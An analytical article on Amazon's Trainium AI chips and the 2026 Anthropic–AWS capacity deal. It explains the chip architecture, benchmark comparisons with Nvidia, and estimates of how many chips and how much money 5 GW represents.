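Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say Trainium is becoming a custom chip programme for Anthropic. That describes Anthropic's influence fairly well, but a company that commissions a custom chip normally keeps it for itself, whereas Amazon says Anthropic's feedback also benefits other AWS customers. Those benefits may soon extend beyond AWS customers. Amazon moved Annapurna out of AWS's chain of command in December 2025, and it plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027, as Xie and colleagues report.

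### What changed in April 2026

Rainier was one cluster of Trainium2 chips in the United States. The April deal covers ten years and several generations of Trainium, along with Graviton processors and inference in Asia and Europe. Much of the new capacity doesn't need to join Rainier's network. A data centre in Europe serving European users can run independently, and a later training cluster built from Trainium4 could too.

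Amazon calls Rainier a "template" for building on this scale, as it did at the opening six months earlier. AWS can mainly copy the building design and the way the chips are connected. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the buildings as identical to the air-cooled data centres AWS was putting up five years before, and a familiar design is quicker to repeat than a new one. Trainium2 uses less power than the largest Nvidia chips, so AWS can cool it with outside air and needs no cooling water at New Carlisle from October to March. In 2025 Amazon announced a further $15 billion of data centres in northern Indiana, with 2.4 GW of capacity and the same infrastructure as Rainier, although it said they would serve AI and cloud computing in general.

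The April deal's 5 GW is equivalent to about 2.3 complete New Carlisle campuses if it means facility power, and 2.6 if it means IT power. The finished campus will use 2.2 GW of electricity, according to Weise and Metz, while Epoch AI projects 1.925 GW of IT power by early 2028. The two figures are consistent if, as Patel and colleagues expect, cooling and other overheads bring the campus's total draw to 1.10 to 1.15 times its IT power, or 2.1 to 2.2 GW.

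Anthropic's announcement indicates that the 5 GW is all new capacity. If so, the 910 MW already running at New Carlisle in March 2026 doesn't count towards it. Only about 1 GW of the planned IT power there remained to be switched on, so even if Anthropic gets every later building on the campus, Amazon will have to find about four-fifths of the 5 GW at other sites.

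## How does Trainium work, and how does it compare with Nvidia's chips?

The cluster at New Carlisle opened with Trainium2 chips, but most of the new capacity will probably use Trainium3, Trainium4 or later designs. Trainium2 and Trainium3 share a basic layout. Each chip has eight large processors called NeuronCores and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's parameters and users' stored conversations. Each core contains a grid of multipliers for matrix operations, three smaller units for other arithmetic, and two small, fast memories.

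### One matrix multiplication, step by step

Suppose one layer of a model processes 512 tokens together on a single Trainium3 core. Each token reaches the layer as a list of 4,096 numbers, and the core multiplies each list by a table of 4,096 × 4,096 parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the table takes up 32 megabytes, the full capacity of the core's scratchpad memory (SBUF). The core therefore must process the table in pieces called tiles.

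First, units called DMA (direct memory access) engines copy data from HBM into SBUF. The token lists take up only 4 megabytes and can stay there throughout, while the engines keep replacing the parameter tiles. SBUF consists of 128 strips that the core reads in parallel, so a tile can have at most 128 rows, according to *Neuron Learning Notes* (2026). When a DMA engine finishes a copy, it signals that the data is ready.

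The core then copies a tile of 128 × 128 parameters from SBUF into the grid, one parameter per multiplier. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* calls the instruction for this step LoadStationary, because the parameters then stay where they are. A second instruction, MultiplyMoving, sends the token data across the grid, one token per clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies its parameter by the number passing through, adds the product to a running total from the multiplier before it, and passes the total on. Each total that leaves the grid is the sum of 128 products. Engineers call such a grid a systolic array, because data moves through it in regular beats, like blood pumped by a heart.

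Each output needs 4,096 products, so the core repeats the process with 32 tiles. The accumulator memory, PSUM, stores the totals and adds the results of each pass to them. The 128 × 512 totals in this example take four bytes each, which fills an eighth of PSUM's 2 megabytes. After the last pass, one of the core's other units reads the totals, applies the next operation, and writes the results to SBUF, where the next multiplication can use them without fetching them from HBM.

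The whole table takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 tiles. The grid runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second, so 512 tokens cross it in 213 nanoseconds. One core therefore needs at least 220 microseconds for the table, and eight cores sharing the work need about 27 microseconds. Each core's share of the HBM bandwidth delivers a new parameter tile in about 53 nanoseconds, so the DMA engines can fetch the next tile while the grid processes the current one, as long as the software starts the copy early enough.

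### Smaller numbers and faster exponentials

The example used 16-bit numbers in a format called BF16. With 8-bit numbers, each multiplier in Trainium3 handles four pairs per cycle instead of one. This raises a core's peak from 79 to 315 teraflops (trillions of operations a second), and the chip's to 2,517.

Eight-bit formats cover a much narrower range of values than BF16, so software has to rescale numbers before converting them. If it uses one scaling factor for a whole table, a single unusually large value can make most of the others round to zero. Trainium3 uses a method called microscaling, which gives every group of 32 numbers its own scaling factor, so an outlier can affect only the other 31 numbers in its group. Computing all those factors is extra work, Trainium's chief architect, Ron Diamant, said in a December 2025 talk, according to an automatic transcript Kazuya published in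 *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Trainium3 does that work in separate circuits instead of its main arithmetic units.

Speeding up multiplication can also make other steps the bottleneck. In a language model's attention step, the chip computes many exponentials between two of the multiplications, using higher precision to keep the model accurate. Suppose the multiplications for a block of text take 40 microseconds and the exponentials take 30. The two can overlap, so the multiplications determine the speed. If 8-bit numbers cut the multiplications to 10 microseconds, the exponentials still take 30, and the grid is idle two-thirds of the time. Trainium3 has an instruction that computes exponentials four times as fast, which would cut their time to 7.5 microseconds and keep the grid busy. Patel, Nishball and Chu point out in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (2025) that Nvidia had the same problem with its Blackwell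 GPUs and doubled the speed of exponentials in the next version.

### Why Trainium has been harder to program than a GPU

A GPU instead divides its work among many smaller processors. According to Peake, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs contain about a hundred or more of these, which together keep thousands of threads in progress. A thread is a short sequence of instructions applied to its own small piece of data. When one group of threads waits for memory, the hardware switches to another group whose data has arrived. GPUs also have caches, memories that automatically keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units. A programmer can leave much of the timing to the hardware and still get reasonable speed.

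On Trainium, software has to plan the timing in advance. AWS's *NeuronCore-v3 Architecture* describes the on-chip memory as software-managed, meaning that data enters SBUF only when a program puts it there. That program usually comes from AWS's Neuron compiler, which translates a model into instructions for each unit. Programmers who want more control can write kernels directly in NKI (Neuron Kernel Interface).

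The programmer then has to follow strict rules for arranging data in memory. For 8-bit multiplication, for example, numbers 128 places apart in a row of a 512-column table have to be stored next to each other in SBUF, in groups of four. Tables that don't divide evenly into tiles also waste capacity. A table 130 columns wide needs two tiles, and the second uses only 2 of the grid's 128 columns, so across the two tiles about half the multipliers do nothing useful. GPUs also work best with certain sizes, but far more programmers have already written code that handles them.

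In return, Trainium needs less circuitry for control, and its speed is easier to predict. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) measured the chip's units one by one in *AWS Challenger* and found that they performed as a calculation from first principles would predict. Trainium3 reached its full memory bandwidth even when moving small pieces of data, which they say Nvidia's GPUs can't do. It also has separate small cores for communicating with other chips. On a GPU, communication runs on the same processors as the arithmetic, and programmers have to decide how many to give to each.

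The two designs are becoming more alike. Nvidia added matrix units to its GPUs in 2017, then hardware for moving tiles of data, and more recently a dedicated memory for running totals. These correspond roughly to Trainium's grid, DMA engines and PSUM. Chen and colleagues see them as additions to a chip designed for graphics, whereas Annapurna's engineers designed Trainium around tiles from the start.

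Software support has been a larger obstacle than the hardware rules. Programmers control Nvidia's GPUs through the company's CUDA programming system, which dates from 2006. Patel and colleagues attribute much of CUDA's strength to millions of outside developers who have contributed code. A researcher who wants to try an unusual operation on a GPU can often find a working kernel for it, but on Trainium someone may have to write one.

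AWS's priorities also favoured expert users. When Trainium3 came out, its software made each chip appear as at least four separate devices, each with at most 36 gigabytes of memory. A researcher whose experiment needed 50 gigabytes had to split it across devices, although it would have fitted on one Nvidia H100, which has 80. Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers preferred the separate devices, because controlling each core directly let them avoid moving data unnecessarily. AWS planned to offer the whole chip as one device by mid-2026.

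### From Trainium2 to Trainium4

The Trainium2 and Trainium3 figures come mainly from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. The Trainium4 figures apply the multiples that AWS chief executive Matt Garman gave at re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, on 1 December 2026. Haranas reported those multiples. A dash means Garman gave no figure.

| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit compute (BF16), teraflops | 667 | 671 | – |
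| 8-bit compute (FP8), teraflops | 1,299 | 2,517 | – |
| 4-bit compute (FP4), teraflops | Not supported | 2,517 | About 25,000 |
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 144 GB | About 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth, terabytes a second | 2.9 | 4.9 | About 24.5 |
| Chips per UltraServer | 64 | 64 or 144 | – |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 5 nm | TSMC 3 nm | – |
| General availability | December 2024 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 (expected) |

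Trainium3 does 8-bit arithmetic nearly twice as fast as Trainium2, but 16-bit arithmetic at about the same speed. Patel and colleagues say the designers achieved this without a larger chip or more power by concentrating on 8-bit numbers and using a newer manufacturing process. The choice suits Anthropic, whose engineers can train models with 8-bit numbers. Most other developers know how to train only in BF16, a 16-bit format, so Trainium3's grid is no faster for them than Trainium2's.

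Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) advertised 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer. About half of that improvement comes from having more chips. The largest Trainium3 UltraServer has 144 chips, 2.25 times the Trainium2 UltraServer's 64, and each chip is 1.94 times as fast at 8-bit work.

Patel and colleagues predicted last December that most of the Trainium3 chips AWS installs in 2026 would be in a 64-chip, air-cooled version of the system. The 144-chip version needs liquid cooling, which many data centres lack. AWS can put the air-cooled version in older buildings without waiting for new ones.

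Both versions connect their chips through switches, while Trainium2's chips connect directly to their neighbours. The change helps with mixture-of-experts models, whose parameters form many groups, called experts, with each token using only a few of them. Amazon's Ergo, for example, sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share, according to Xie and colleagues. The experts sit on different chips, so each chip may have to send data to many others at once at every mixture-of-experts layer. On Trainium2, much of that traffic passes through chips in between and competes for the same links.

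Patel and colleagues estimate that a 64-chip system is enough for mixture-of-experts models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters, while models above 4 trillion would benefit from 144 chips. The first switches AWS used had too few ports to link every pair of chips directly, so some data still needed several hops. AWS designed the racks to accept larger switches later.

Judging by its specifications, Trainium3's main weakness is 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's recent GPUs compute faster with 4-bit numbers than with 8-bit ones, but Trainium3 doesn't. Its hardware also doesn't support NVFP4, an Nvidia 4-bit format that rounds less coarsely than the one Trainium3 uses. Patel and colleagues report that some Western AI labs already train partly in NVFP4, and they warn that Trainium3 will fare worse if the practice spreads. Operators can still store parameters in 4 bits and convert them to 8 on the chip, which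 reduces memory traffic but doesn't speed up the multiplication.

Trainium4 is meant to fix this, with ten times the 4-bit compute of Trainium3. AWS says the chip has beaten its early targets. When the company announced it in December 2025, the goal was at least a sixfold gain in performance, Dotson reported. Patel and colleagues expected four times the memory bandwidth, and Garman now promises five. These are the manufacturer's chip-level figures, and customers can't test them until AWS deploys Trainium4. According to Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026), AWS only previewed the chip at re:Invent.

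Each generation also does more work with the same power, which matters for a contract measured in gigawatts. Amazon says the Trainium3 UltraServer is four times as energy-efficient as its predecessor. In his talk, Diamant claimed that Trainium3 generates five times as many tokens per megawatt when running an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. Both comparisons are with Trainium2, so they don't show whether Trainium3 uses less energy than an Nvidia GPU for the same work.

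### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

Ergo shows how far memory lags behind arithmetic when a model writes text. Each token uses 55 billion of the model's 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, holding the model takes at least eight Trainium3 chips, which together can read 8 × 4.9 = 39.2 terabytes a second from HBM.

To produce one token for one user, the eight chips have to read 55 gigabytes of parameters, which takes 1.4 milliseconds at their combined 39,200 gigabytes a second. They also have to do 110 billion operations, two for each parameter, which takes about 5.5 microseconds at their peak 8-bit speed. The multipliers would be busy only 0.4% of the time, and the time spent reading parameters would limit the user to about 710 tokens a second. If Trainium4 delivers five times the bandwidth, the limit would rise to about 3,600.

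When the chips serve many users at once, reading the parameters takes as long as the arithmetic once each parameter is used for about 257 tokens. Ergo sends each token to only 8 of its 256 experts, so an average expert receives one token in 32. For that expert to receive 257 tokens, about 8,200 users would have to be waiting for a token at the same moment. This is one reason operators spread such models over many chips and send large numbers of requests to the same group of chips.

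Ergo's actual speed on Trainium3 alone is 400 tokens a second, but this doesn't directly test the estimate because a larger group of chips would have a higher limit. The estimate also leaves out the time the chips spend reading stored conversations and exchanging results.

Trainium3SR, the new system at re:Invent, addresses the memory limit by generating the answer on a companion chip that uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the same type of memory as SBUF. SRAM sits on the same silicon as the arithmetic units, so data travels a much shorter distance than it would from HBM. This is how Ergo reaches up to 2,200 tokens a second.

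The drawback of SRAM is its small capacity. A Trainium3 chip has 256 megabytes of SBUF memory in total, compared with 144 gigabytes of HBM. Holding Ergo in SBUF alone would take about 4,100 Trainium3 chips. A chip built mainly around SRAM can hold more, but an operator still needs many of them for a large model. The extra speed is therefore most likely to be worthwhile for customers willing to pay more for quick answers, such as programmers waiting for a coding agent. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, so it has had no effect on the capacity Anthropic has used so far in 2026. AWS plans to add capacity over the next few months.

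### How Trainium3 did in the AgentX test

The best public comparison with Nvidia comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its AgentX test replays recorded sessions of coding agents, which write software by repeatedly reading files and running commands. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the recordings come from 393 sessions that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, agreed to share. The median request contained about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output. About 44% of the sessions started secondary agents.

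SemiAnalysis tested all the chips with GLM-5.2/5.3, an open model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, rather than Claude. The model ran at 4-bit precision. The test measures how many tokens a system processes per dollar while giving about nine in ten users at least a given speed.

In the AgentX benchmark, Trainium3 processed 1.98 to 2.28 times as many tokens per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, depending on the speed. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) covers the same test but gives a much smaller figure in its headline.

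The two figures fit together once cost is taken out. SemiAnalysis assumes that an hour of one Trainium3 chip costs its owner $1.05 and an hour of one GB300 chip $2.31. Trainium3 thus costs 45% as much. Multiplying the best result by that ratio gives 2.28 × 1.05 ÷ 2.31 = 1.04, a lead of 4% per chip. EconoTimes did not define its 4%, but this is almost certainly what it measures. The same calculation works at the other speeds Faisal gives:

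| Speed for the user (tokens a second) | Trainium3 relative to GB300, per dollar | Trainium3 relative to GB300, per chip |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

Per chip, Trainium3 performs about as well as Nvidia's GB300, though it is slightly behind at most speeds. That is still a good result, because Trainium3's peak 8-bit speed is lower than that of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as 3DTested's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* notes. SemiAnalysis credited the way Amazon's system spreads a model's experts over many chips. But nearly all of Trainium3's advantage per dollar comes from the chip's lower assumed cost.

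Those costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates of what a large cloud company pays to own and run each chip, and neither Amazon nor Nvidia has confirmed them. Trainium3 would have to cost about twice the estimate, over $2 an hour, to lose its lead at any of the four speeds. If it cost 50% more than estimated, its best result would fall from 2.28 to 1.52 times the GB300's.

Trainium3 was slower to start answering. At each system's peak performance, nine in ten requests got their first token within 1.8 seconds on the GB300 and within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3. A coding agent makes many requests in a row, and an extra 2.7 seconds on each of 50 requests would add more than two minutes, although most requests would be faster than this. Chen and colleagues found total response times competitive but named time to first token as the main thing AWS still had to improve.

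The GB300 is also no longer Nvidia's best product. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 beat every accelerator on cost except Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, at all the speeds they tested. Faisal reports that in Nvidia's own results on the same website, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Amazon likewise submitted the Trainium3 results itself, on 25 November 2026, and SemiAnalysis labelled them an official preview that might change as it checked them.

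AWS began renting out Vera Rubin servers on 1 December. Garman said they were two and a half times as fast as GB300 servers at inference. AWS doesn't expect Trainium4 in production until the second half of 2027, so for most of a year Vera Rubin may stay ahead of the Trainium chips customers can rent. Trainium's main advantage is its lower cost, and Nvidia can also narrow that by cutting its prices.

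These results are only a rough guide to how Claude would perform. Anthropic has not published Claude's size or structure, and a model with different proportions could suit one chip better than another. The test also ran on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, while Patel and colleagues report that Anthropic uses its own serving software and kernels on Trainium. Jonathan Gray, who leads Anthropic's inference work on Trainium, showed kernels that kept Trainium3's grid busy 90% of the time, according to Kazuya. Such figures cover individual operations, and the figure for a complete model would be lower. Still, Anthropic's own code may get more from Trainium3 than the AgentX software did. Its engineers could also write better code for Nvidia's chips, so the gap wouldn't necessarily widen.

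Google's TPU, which Anthropic also rents, is another cheaper alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. SemiAnalysis tested both Trainium and the TPU and put both chips at 1.2 to 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. The case for Trainium over a TPU is therefore much less clear than the case for Trainium over Nvidia's GB300.

### How good is Trainium for training?

Inference is easier than training for Trainium's software. A company may serve the same model for months, so its engineers can spend weeks tuning a few kernels. Researchers preparing a training run try many model designs, and each may need operations that nobody has tuned yet. In *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) say Trainium used to fall short in this kind of experimentation. Their October article draws on a couple of weeks of work with Trainium3 racks.

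The biggest improvement they found is in how Trainium runs PyTorch, the software most researchers use to write and train models. On a GPU, PyTorch normally runs each line of a program immediately, so a researcher can inspect intermediate results and find mistakes quickly. On Trainium, PyTorch used to rely on an add-on, PyTorch/XLA, which recorded a series of operations before compiling them together. Researchers had to insert special commands into their programs and replace PyTorch's standard tools for splitting work across chips.

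AWS now has a native version, TorchNeuron, which runs PyTorch the way GPU users expect. In principle, a researcher can move a program from a GPU by changing "cuda" to "neuron" where the code names the device. Chen and Patel liked the software overall, but they ran into a couple of bugs and called it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

They preferred Trainium's profiler, though, to those of Nvidia and AMD. A profiler records what each part of a chip does over time, which helps engineers see, for example, when the grid is waiting for data from HBM. Because software controls the timing on Trainium, they can usually change the program to remove the wait. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's performance engineers also preferred Trainium's profiler to Nvidia's tools. AWS is also working on reliability, and runs automated tests of its software on up to 80,000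 processor cores.

Expert programming can still speed up training on Trainium3, according to AWS's own figures from December 2025. When training ordinary models, in which every token uses all the parameters, the chip devoted 43% of its peak 16-bit arithmetic to useful work with the new PyTorch software and about 60% with hand-written kernels. At those rates, a training run that took 30 days with the standard software would take about 21.5 days with the hand-written kernels. For mixture-of-experts models, AWS claimed 20–30% with the standard software and more than 40% with hand-written kernels. These were launch figures, and Patel and colleagues expected the standard software to catch up gradually.

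The remaining weaknesses matter less to Anthropic than to most customers because Anthropic already has engineers who write kernels for Trainium. Better PyTorch support still helps its researchers test new ideas, since writing kernels by hand for an experiment that may fail is a poor use of time.

### Amazon's price claims

Amazon's price claims cover different chips and workloads. Amazon states some as extra work per dollar and others as savings, so the table converts each to both forms.

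| Source | Comparison | Work per dollar | Saving for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jassy, April 2026 | Trainium2 with comparable GPUs | About 1.3 times | About 23% |
| Amazon, 2025 | Training on Trainium with "alternatives" | Up to 2 times | Up to 50% |
| AgentX, November 2026 | Inference on Trainium3 with GB300 | 1.98 to 2.28 times | About 50–56% |

The AgentX results make Jassy's 30% figure look plausible, even cautious, but they don't test it, because he was comparing an older chip with older GPUs. Amazon named Anthropic among six customers that had cut training costs by up to 50%. That figure is the best case among the six, and Amazon did not say which alternatives it was comparing Trainium with. The AgentX results can't be used to check that claim, because they measure inference, not training.

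AWS also says a Trainium3 UltraServer can match or exceed the total output of Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs, EconoTimes reported. This claim is weaker than it sounds because the largest UltraServer has 144 chips, so each would need only half the performance of an Nvidia GPU to meet it. In AgentX, Trainium3 did considerably better than that per chip.

The last row of the table also differs from the first two in that it uses SemiAnalysis's estimate of what the chips cost their owner. Customers pay a price that includes Amazon's profit. Suppose Amazon charged $1.80 an hour for a Trainium3 chip and another cloud company charged $3 an hour for a GB300. If the chips performed equally, the customer would get 1.67 times as much work per dollar from Trainium3, although the owners' costs differ by a factor of 2.2. Anthropic's saving depends on the price in its contract with AWS, which is not public.

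## How much hardware and money do 5 gigawatts represent?

If 5 GW refers to facility power, it could run roughly 5 to 6 million Trainium2 chips or about 3.4 million Trainium3 chips. These are estimates, because neither company has published a chip count. For comparison, the three largest AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks (New Carlisle, xAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene) have about 2.8 GW of IT power combined.

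### From gigawatts to chips

The number of chips equals the total power divided by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Patel and colleagues put the power draw of a Trainium2 chip at about 500 watts. Multiplying that by Epoch AI's ratios for the rest of the IT equipment (1.74) and for the overheads of an Amazon site (1.2) gives 1,044 watts of facility power per chip, so 1 GW can power about 960,000 chips.

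The rack estimates from Patel and colleagues give a higher chip count. They estimate that a rack of 32 chips draws 24 kilowatts, or 750 watts per chip, including the rack's CPUs and switches. They expected overheads of at least 10% at New Carlisle. At 10%, each chip needs 825 watts, so 1 GW can power 1.21 million chips.

Trainium3's power use is less certain. The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators* reports that it has twice Trainium2's performance and 40% better energy efficiency. If efficiency means computation per watt, the chip draws Trainium2's 500 watts × 2 ÷ 1.4, or about 710 watts. Epoch AI's projection for New Carlisle implies almost the same figure. The last 14 buildings there are projected to add 888 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of 928,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 730,000 Trainium3 chips. That is 1,220 watts of IT power per chip, including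 700 watts for the chip itself.

Other evidence suggests that each Trainium3 chip draws about 500 to 1,000 watts. Patel and colleagues wrote that Trainium3's designers doubled its 8-bit speed within the same power budget, which suggests about 500 watts. Fierce Network's *AWS is developing a new high-power AI chip* supports a higher figure. In it, AWS's Prasad Kalyanaraman, speaking before Trainium2 went on sale, said that chips drawing 1,000 watts or more need liquid cooling and that Trainium3 would need it. AWS has since developed an air-cooled Trainium3 system, so by his rule its chips should draw less than 1,000 watts.

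| Chip and assumption | Facility power per chip (watts) | Chips in 1 GW | Chips in 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, from rack power | 825 | 1.21 million | 6.1 million |
| Trainium2, from chip power | 1,044 | 0.96 million | 4.8 million |
| Trainium3 at 500 watts | 1,044 | 0.96 million | 4.8 million |
| Trainium3 at 700 watts | 1,462 | 0.68 million | 3.4 million |
| Trainium3 at 1,000 watts | 2,088 | 0.48 million | 2.4 million |

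Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026, in a mix of the two chips. If each type used half the power, that would be about 800,000 chips in total.

A gigawatt of Trainium3 probably has fewer chips than a gigawatt of Trainium2 but more total computing power. At 700 watts per chip, 5 GW of Trainium3 has the peak 8-bit speed of about 4.4 million H100s, about 40% more than the 3.1 million for 5 GW of Trainium2. But Amazon advertises a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt, most of which would have to come from faster links between chips and from keeping the hardware busier.

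Most of the 5 GW may use Trainium4 or later chips, which would change the count again. Garman has promised ten times Trainium3's 4-bit speed and twice its power efficiency. If the efficiency figure also applies to 4-bit arithmetic, which Garman didn't specify, each Trainium4 chip would draw about five times as much power as a Trainium3, and 1 GW would power only about 140,000 of them.

The count also depends on what "5 GW" means. This table uses 500 watts for Trainium2 and 700 for Trainium3:

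| If "5 GW" means | Trainium2 chips | Trainium3 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip power | 10.0 million | 7.1 million |
| IT power | 5.7 million | 4.1 million |
| Facility power | 4.8 million | 3.4 million |

If the 5 gigawatts covers only the power drawn by the chips themselves, the chip count roughly doubles, but this is still the least believable of the three readings. The choice between the other two affects the count less than the uncertainty about how much power a Trainium3 chip draws.

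### Checking the estimate against chips in use

AWS has said that Project Rainier opened with roughly half a million Trainium2 chips, so we can use it to check the figure of 870 watts of IT power per chip. At that rate, the chips would need 435 MW. Epoch AI puts the seven buildings that held them at 398 MW, and Patel and colleagues put them at 455 MW, both within 10% of 435 MW. Epoch AI's figure isn't a fully independent check, because it uses chip efficiency as one of its inputs.

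By the same method, the million Trainium2 chips Anthropic was using in April 2026 needed 0.8 to 1.0 GW of facility power. In a separate analysis of chip sales, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and a campus in Madison County, Mississippi, had 320,000. The total of 1.03 million fits Anthropic's "over one million" well, but the ranges are wide, and the Mississippi figure could be anywhere from 190,000 to 540,000.

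Anthropic was probably already using close to a gigawatt before the deal. If the 5 GW is all new capacity and the older chips stay in service, the full amount would bring its total with Amazon to almost 6 GW.

Estimates based on power can also be badly wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI used evidence from the Rainier campuses to estimate that AWS had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. To extend its estimate to all of AWS, Epoch AI had to guess what share of Anthropic's chips were at those two campuses and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used.

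Converting 5 GW into a number of chips doesn't require those guesses, but it does assume that Trainium servers fill the capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted over 1.3 GW of IT capacity at three campuses for Anthropic in September 2025. Those campuses would have held about 1.5 million chips if filled with Trainium2, which is more than AWS had received for all its customers by February 2026. Some of the space must therefore have been empty or held other equipment. The chip counts for 5 GW are best read as the number of chips that the power could support.

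### What the minimum would pay for

Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year. If all 5 GW ran throughout the contract, that would be $2.2 billion per gigawatt per year.

A gigawatt costs far more than that to build:

| Estimate | Cost to build 1 GW | Cost to build 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per GW of facility power | About $30 billion | About $150 billion |
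| Bernstein | About $35 billion | About $175 billion |
| Epoch AI, per GW of IT power | $38 billion | $190 billion |
| Nvidia | $50–60 billion | $250–300 billion |

The Bernstein and Nvidia figures come from *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein, an investment research firm, thought Nvidia's figure was higher because it accounted for future GPUs. All four estimates put 5 GW well above $110 billion. But they don't show whether the minimum could cover the rent, because a tenant pays for only ten years' use of a building that may last thirty.

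A yearly cost makes a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of IT power using Nvidia's GB200 system costs a large American cloud company about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The servers and network cost about $26 billion to buy, and the buildings, land and utility works cost about $12 billion. To spread those sums over the equipment's life and include a return for investors, Epoch AI counts about 24% of the server cost ($6.2 billion) and 13% of the facility cost ($1.6 billion) each year. Electricity adds about $0.6 billion, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and average use of 71%. Maintenance, labour and taxes make up most of the rest.

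At $2.2 billion per gigawatt, the minimum would cover the electricity and the buildings for 5 GW and leave almost nothing for the chips.

At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt of IT power, $11 billion a year pays for about 1.3 GW of IT power, or 1.6 GW of facility power. The annual cost per gigawatt falls to about $7 billion if the servers last seven years and rises to $13 billion if they last only three. Even $7 billion is more than three times the $2.2 billion per gigawatt that comes from spreading $11 billion over 5 GW. These are the owner's costs, so a rental price would normally be higher.

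### Why the minimum looks too small

Amazon's hardware is cheaper than Nvidia's, which explains part of the gap. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a Trainium2 chip costs Amazon about $4,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a B200 GPU would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, although Epoch AI thinks it costs about $6,400 to make. At $4,000 each, the Trainium2 chips for 1 GW of IT power cost about $4.6 billion, but Amazon also has to pay for the servers' other parts, the network and the building.

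SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a Trainium3 chip costs $1.05 an hour, a figure meant to cover all of these. That is about $9,200 a year per chip, or $6.3 billion a year for 1 GW of facility power at 700 watts per chip. At that cost, the minimum would pay for about 1.7 GW. For the minimum to pay for 5 GW throughout, Amazon would have to charge about 37 cents an hour per chip and lose some $20 billion a year. If Trainium3 draws 1,000 watts, a gigawatt holds fewer chips and costs about $4.4 billion a year, still twice what the minimum would provide per gigawatt if spread across 5 GW.

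Epoch AI finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, even though newer chips make computation cheaper. The cost of a gigawatt may therefore not fall much over the decade.

Amazon won't supply all 5 GW from the first day, and this slow build-up explains more of the gap. The table covers four hypothetical schedules, each reaching 1 GW at the end of 2026. For each schedule, it divides the minimum by the capacity available over the contract, measured in gigawatt-years (1 GW running for a year).

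| After the end of 2026 | Gigawatt-years by April 2036 | Minimum per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth to 5 GW by the end of 2030 | 39 | $2.8 billion |
| Steady growth to 5 GW by the end of 2034 | 31 | $3.5 billion |
| Steady growth to 2 GW by the end of 2030, then no more | 17 | $6.5 billion |
| No further growth | 10 | $11.4 billion |

Even if Amazon took until the end of 2034 to supply 5 GW, the minimum would cover only a little over half the estimated cost of running Trainium3. The minimum would match the estimated cost if capacity stopped growing at about 2 GW.

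The money also has to cover Graviton, and perhaps storage and other AWS services. Neither company has said whether rent for the million chips already in use counts towards the minimum. If it does, even less of the $110 billion is left for the new capacity.

Anthropic will probably spend well above the announced minimum if Amazon supplies close to 5 GW. If capacity grew steadily to 5 GW by the end of 2030, running it until April 2036 would cost about $245 billion at SemiAnalysis's estimate for Trainium3, before any profit for Amazon. The price Anthropic pays is not public, so this conclusion is inferred from estimated costs. It is consistent with the April announcements, which give a minimum for spending but a maximum for capacity, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the price per gigawatt.

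### What the Graviton cores are for

Amazon said the tens of millions of Graviton cores in the deal were "to provide superior price performance", and that Anthropic already uses Graviton for a broad range of AI work. Neither company has said what the cores will do, so the uses below are inferences from how AI companies generally work.

Preparing training data is one likely use. Before text reaches an accelerator, programs have to extract it from web pages and files, remove duplicates, filter out poor material and split it into tokens. These jobs involve little matrix multiplication, so they suit a CPU.

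Agents also need CPUs while they work. When a user asks Claude to fix a bug, the model runs on accelerators and produces an instruction, such as a command to open a file or run the program's tests. Software carries out this tool call on an ordinary computer and sends the result back to the model, which produces the next instruction or finishes the task. One task may need dozens of these steps. If Anthropic hosts the work, it can run the commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a faulty or malicious program can do.

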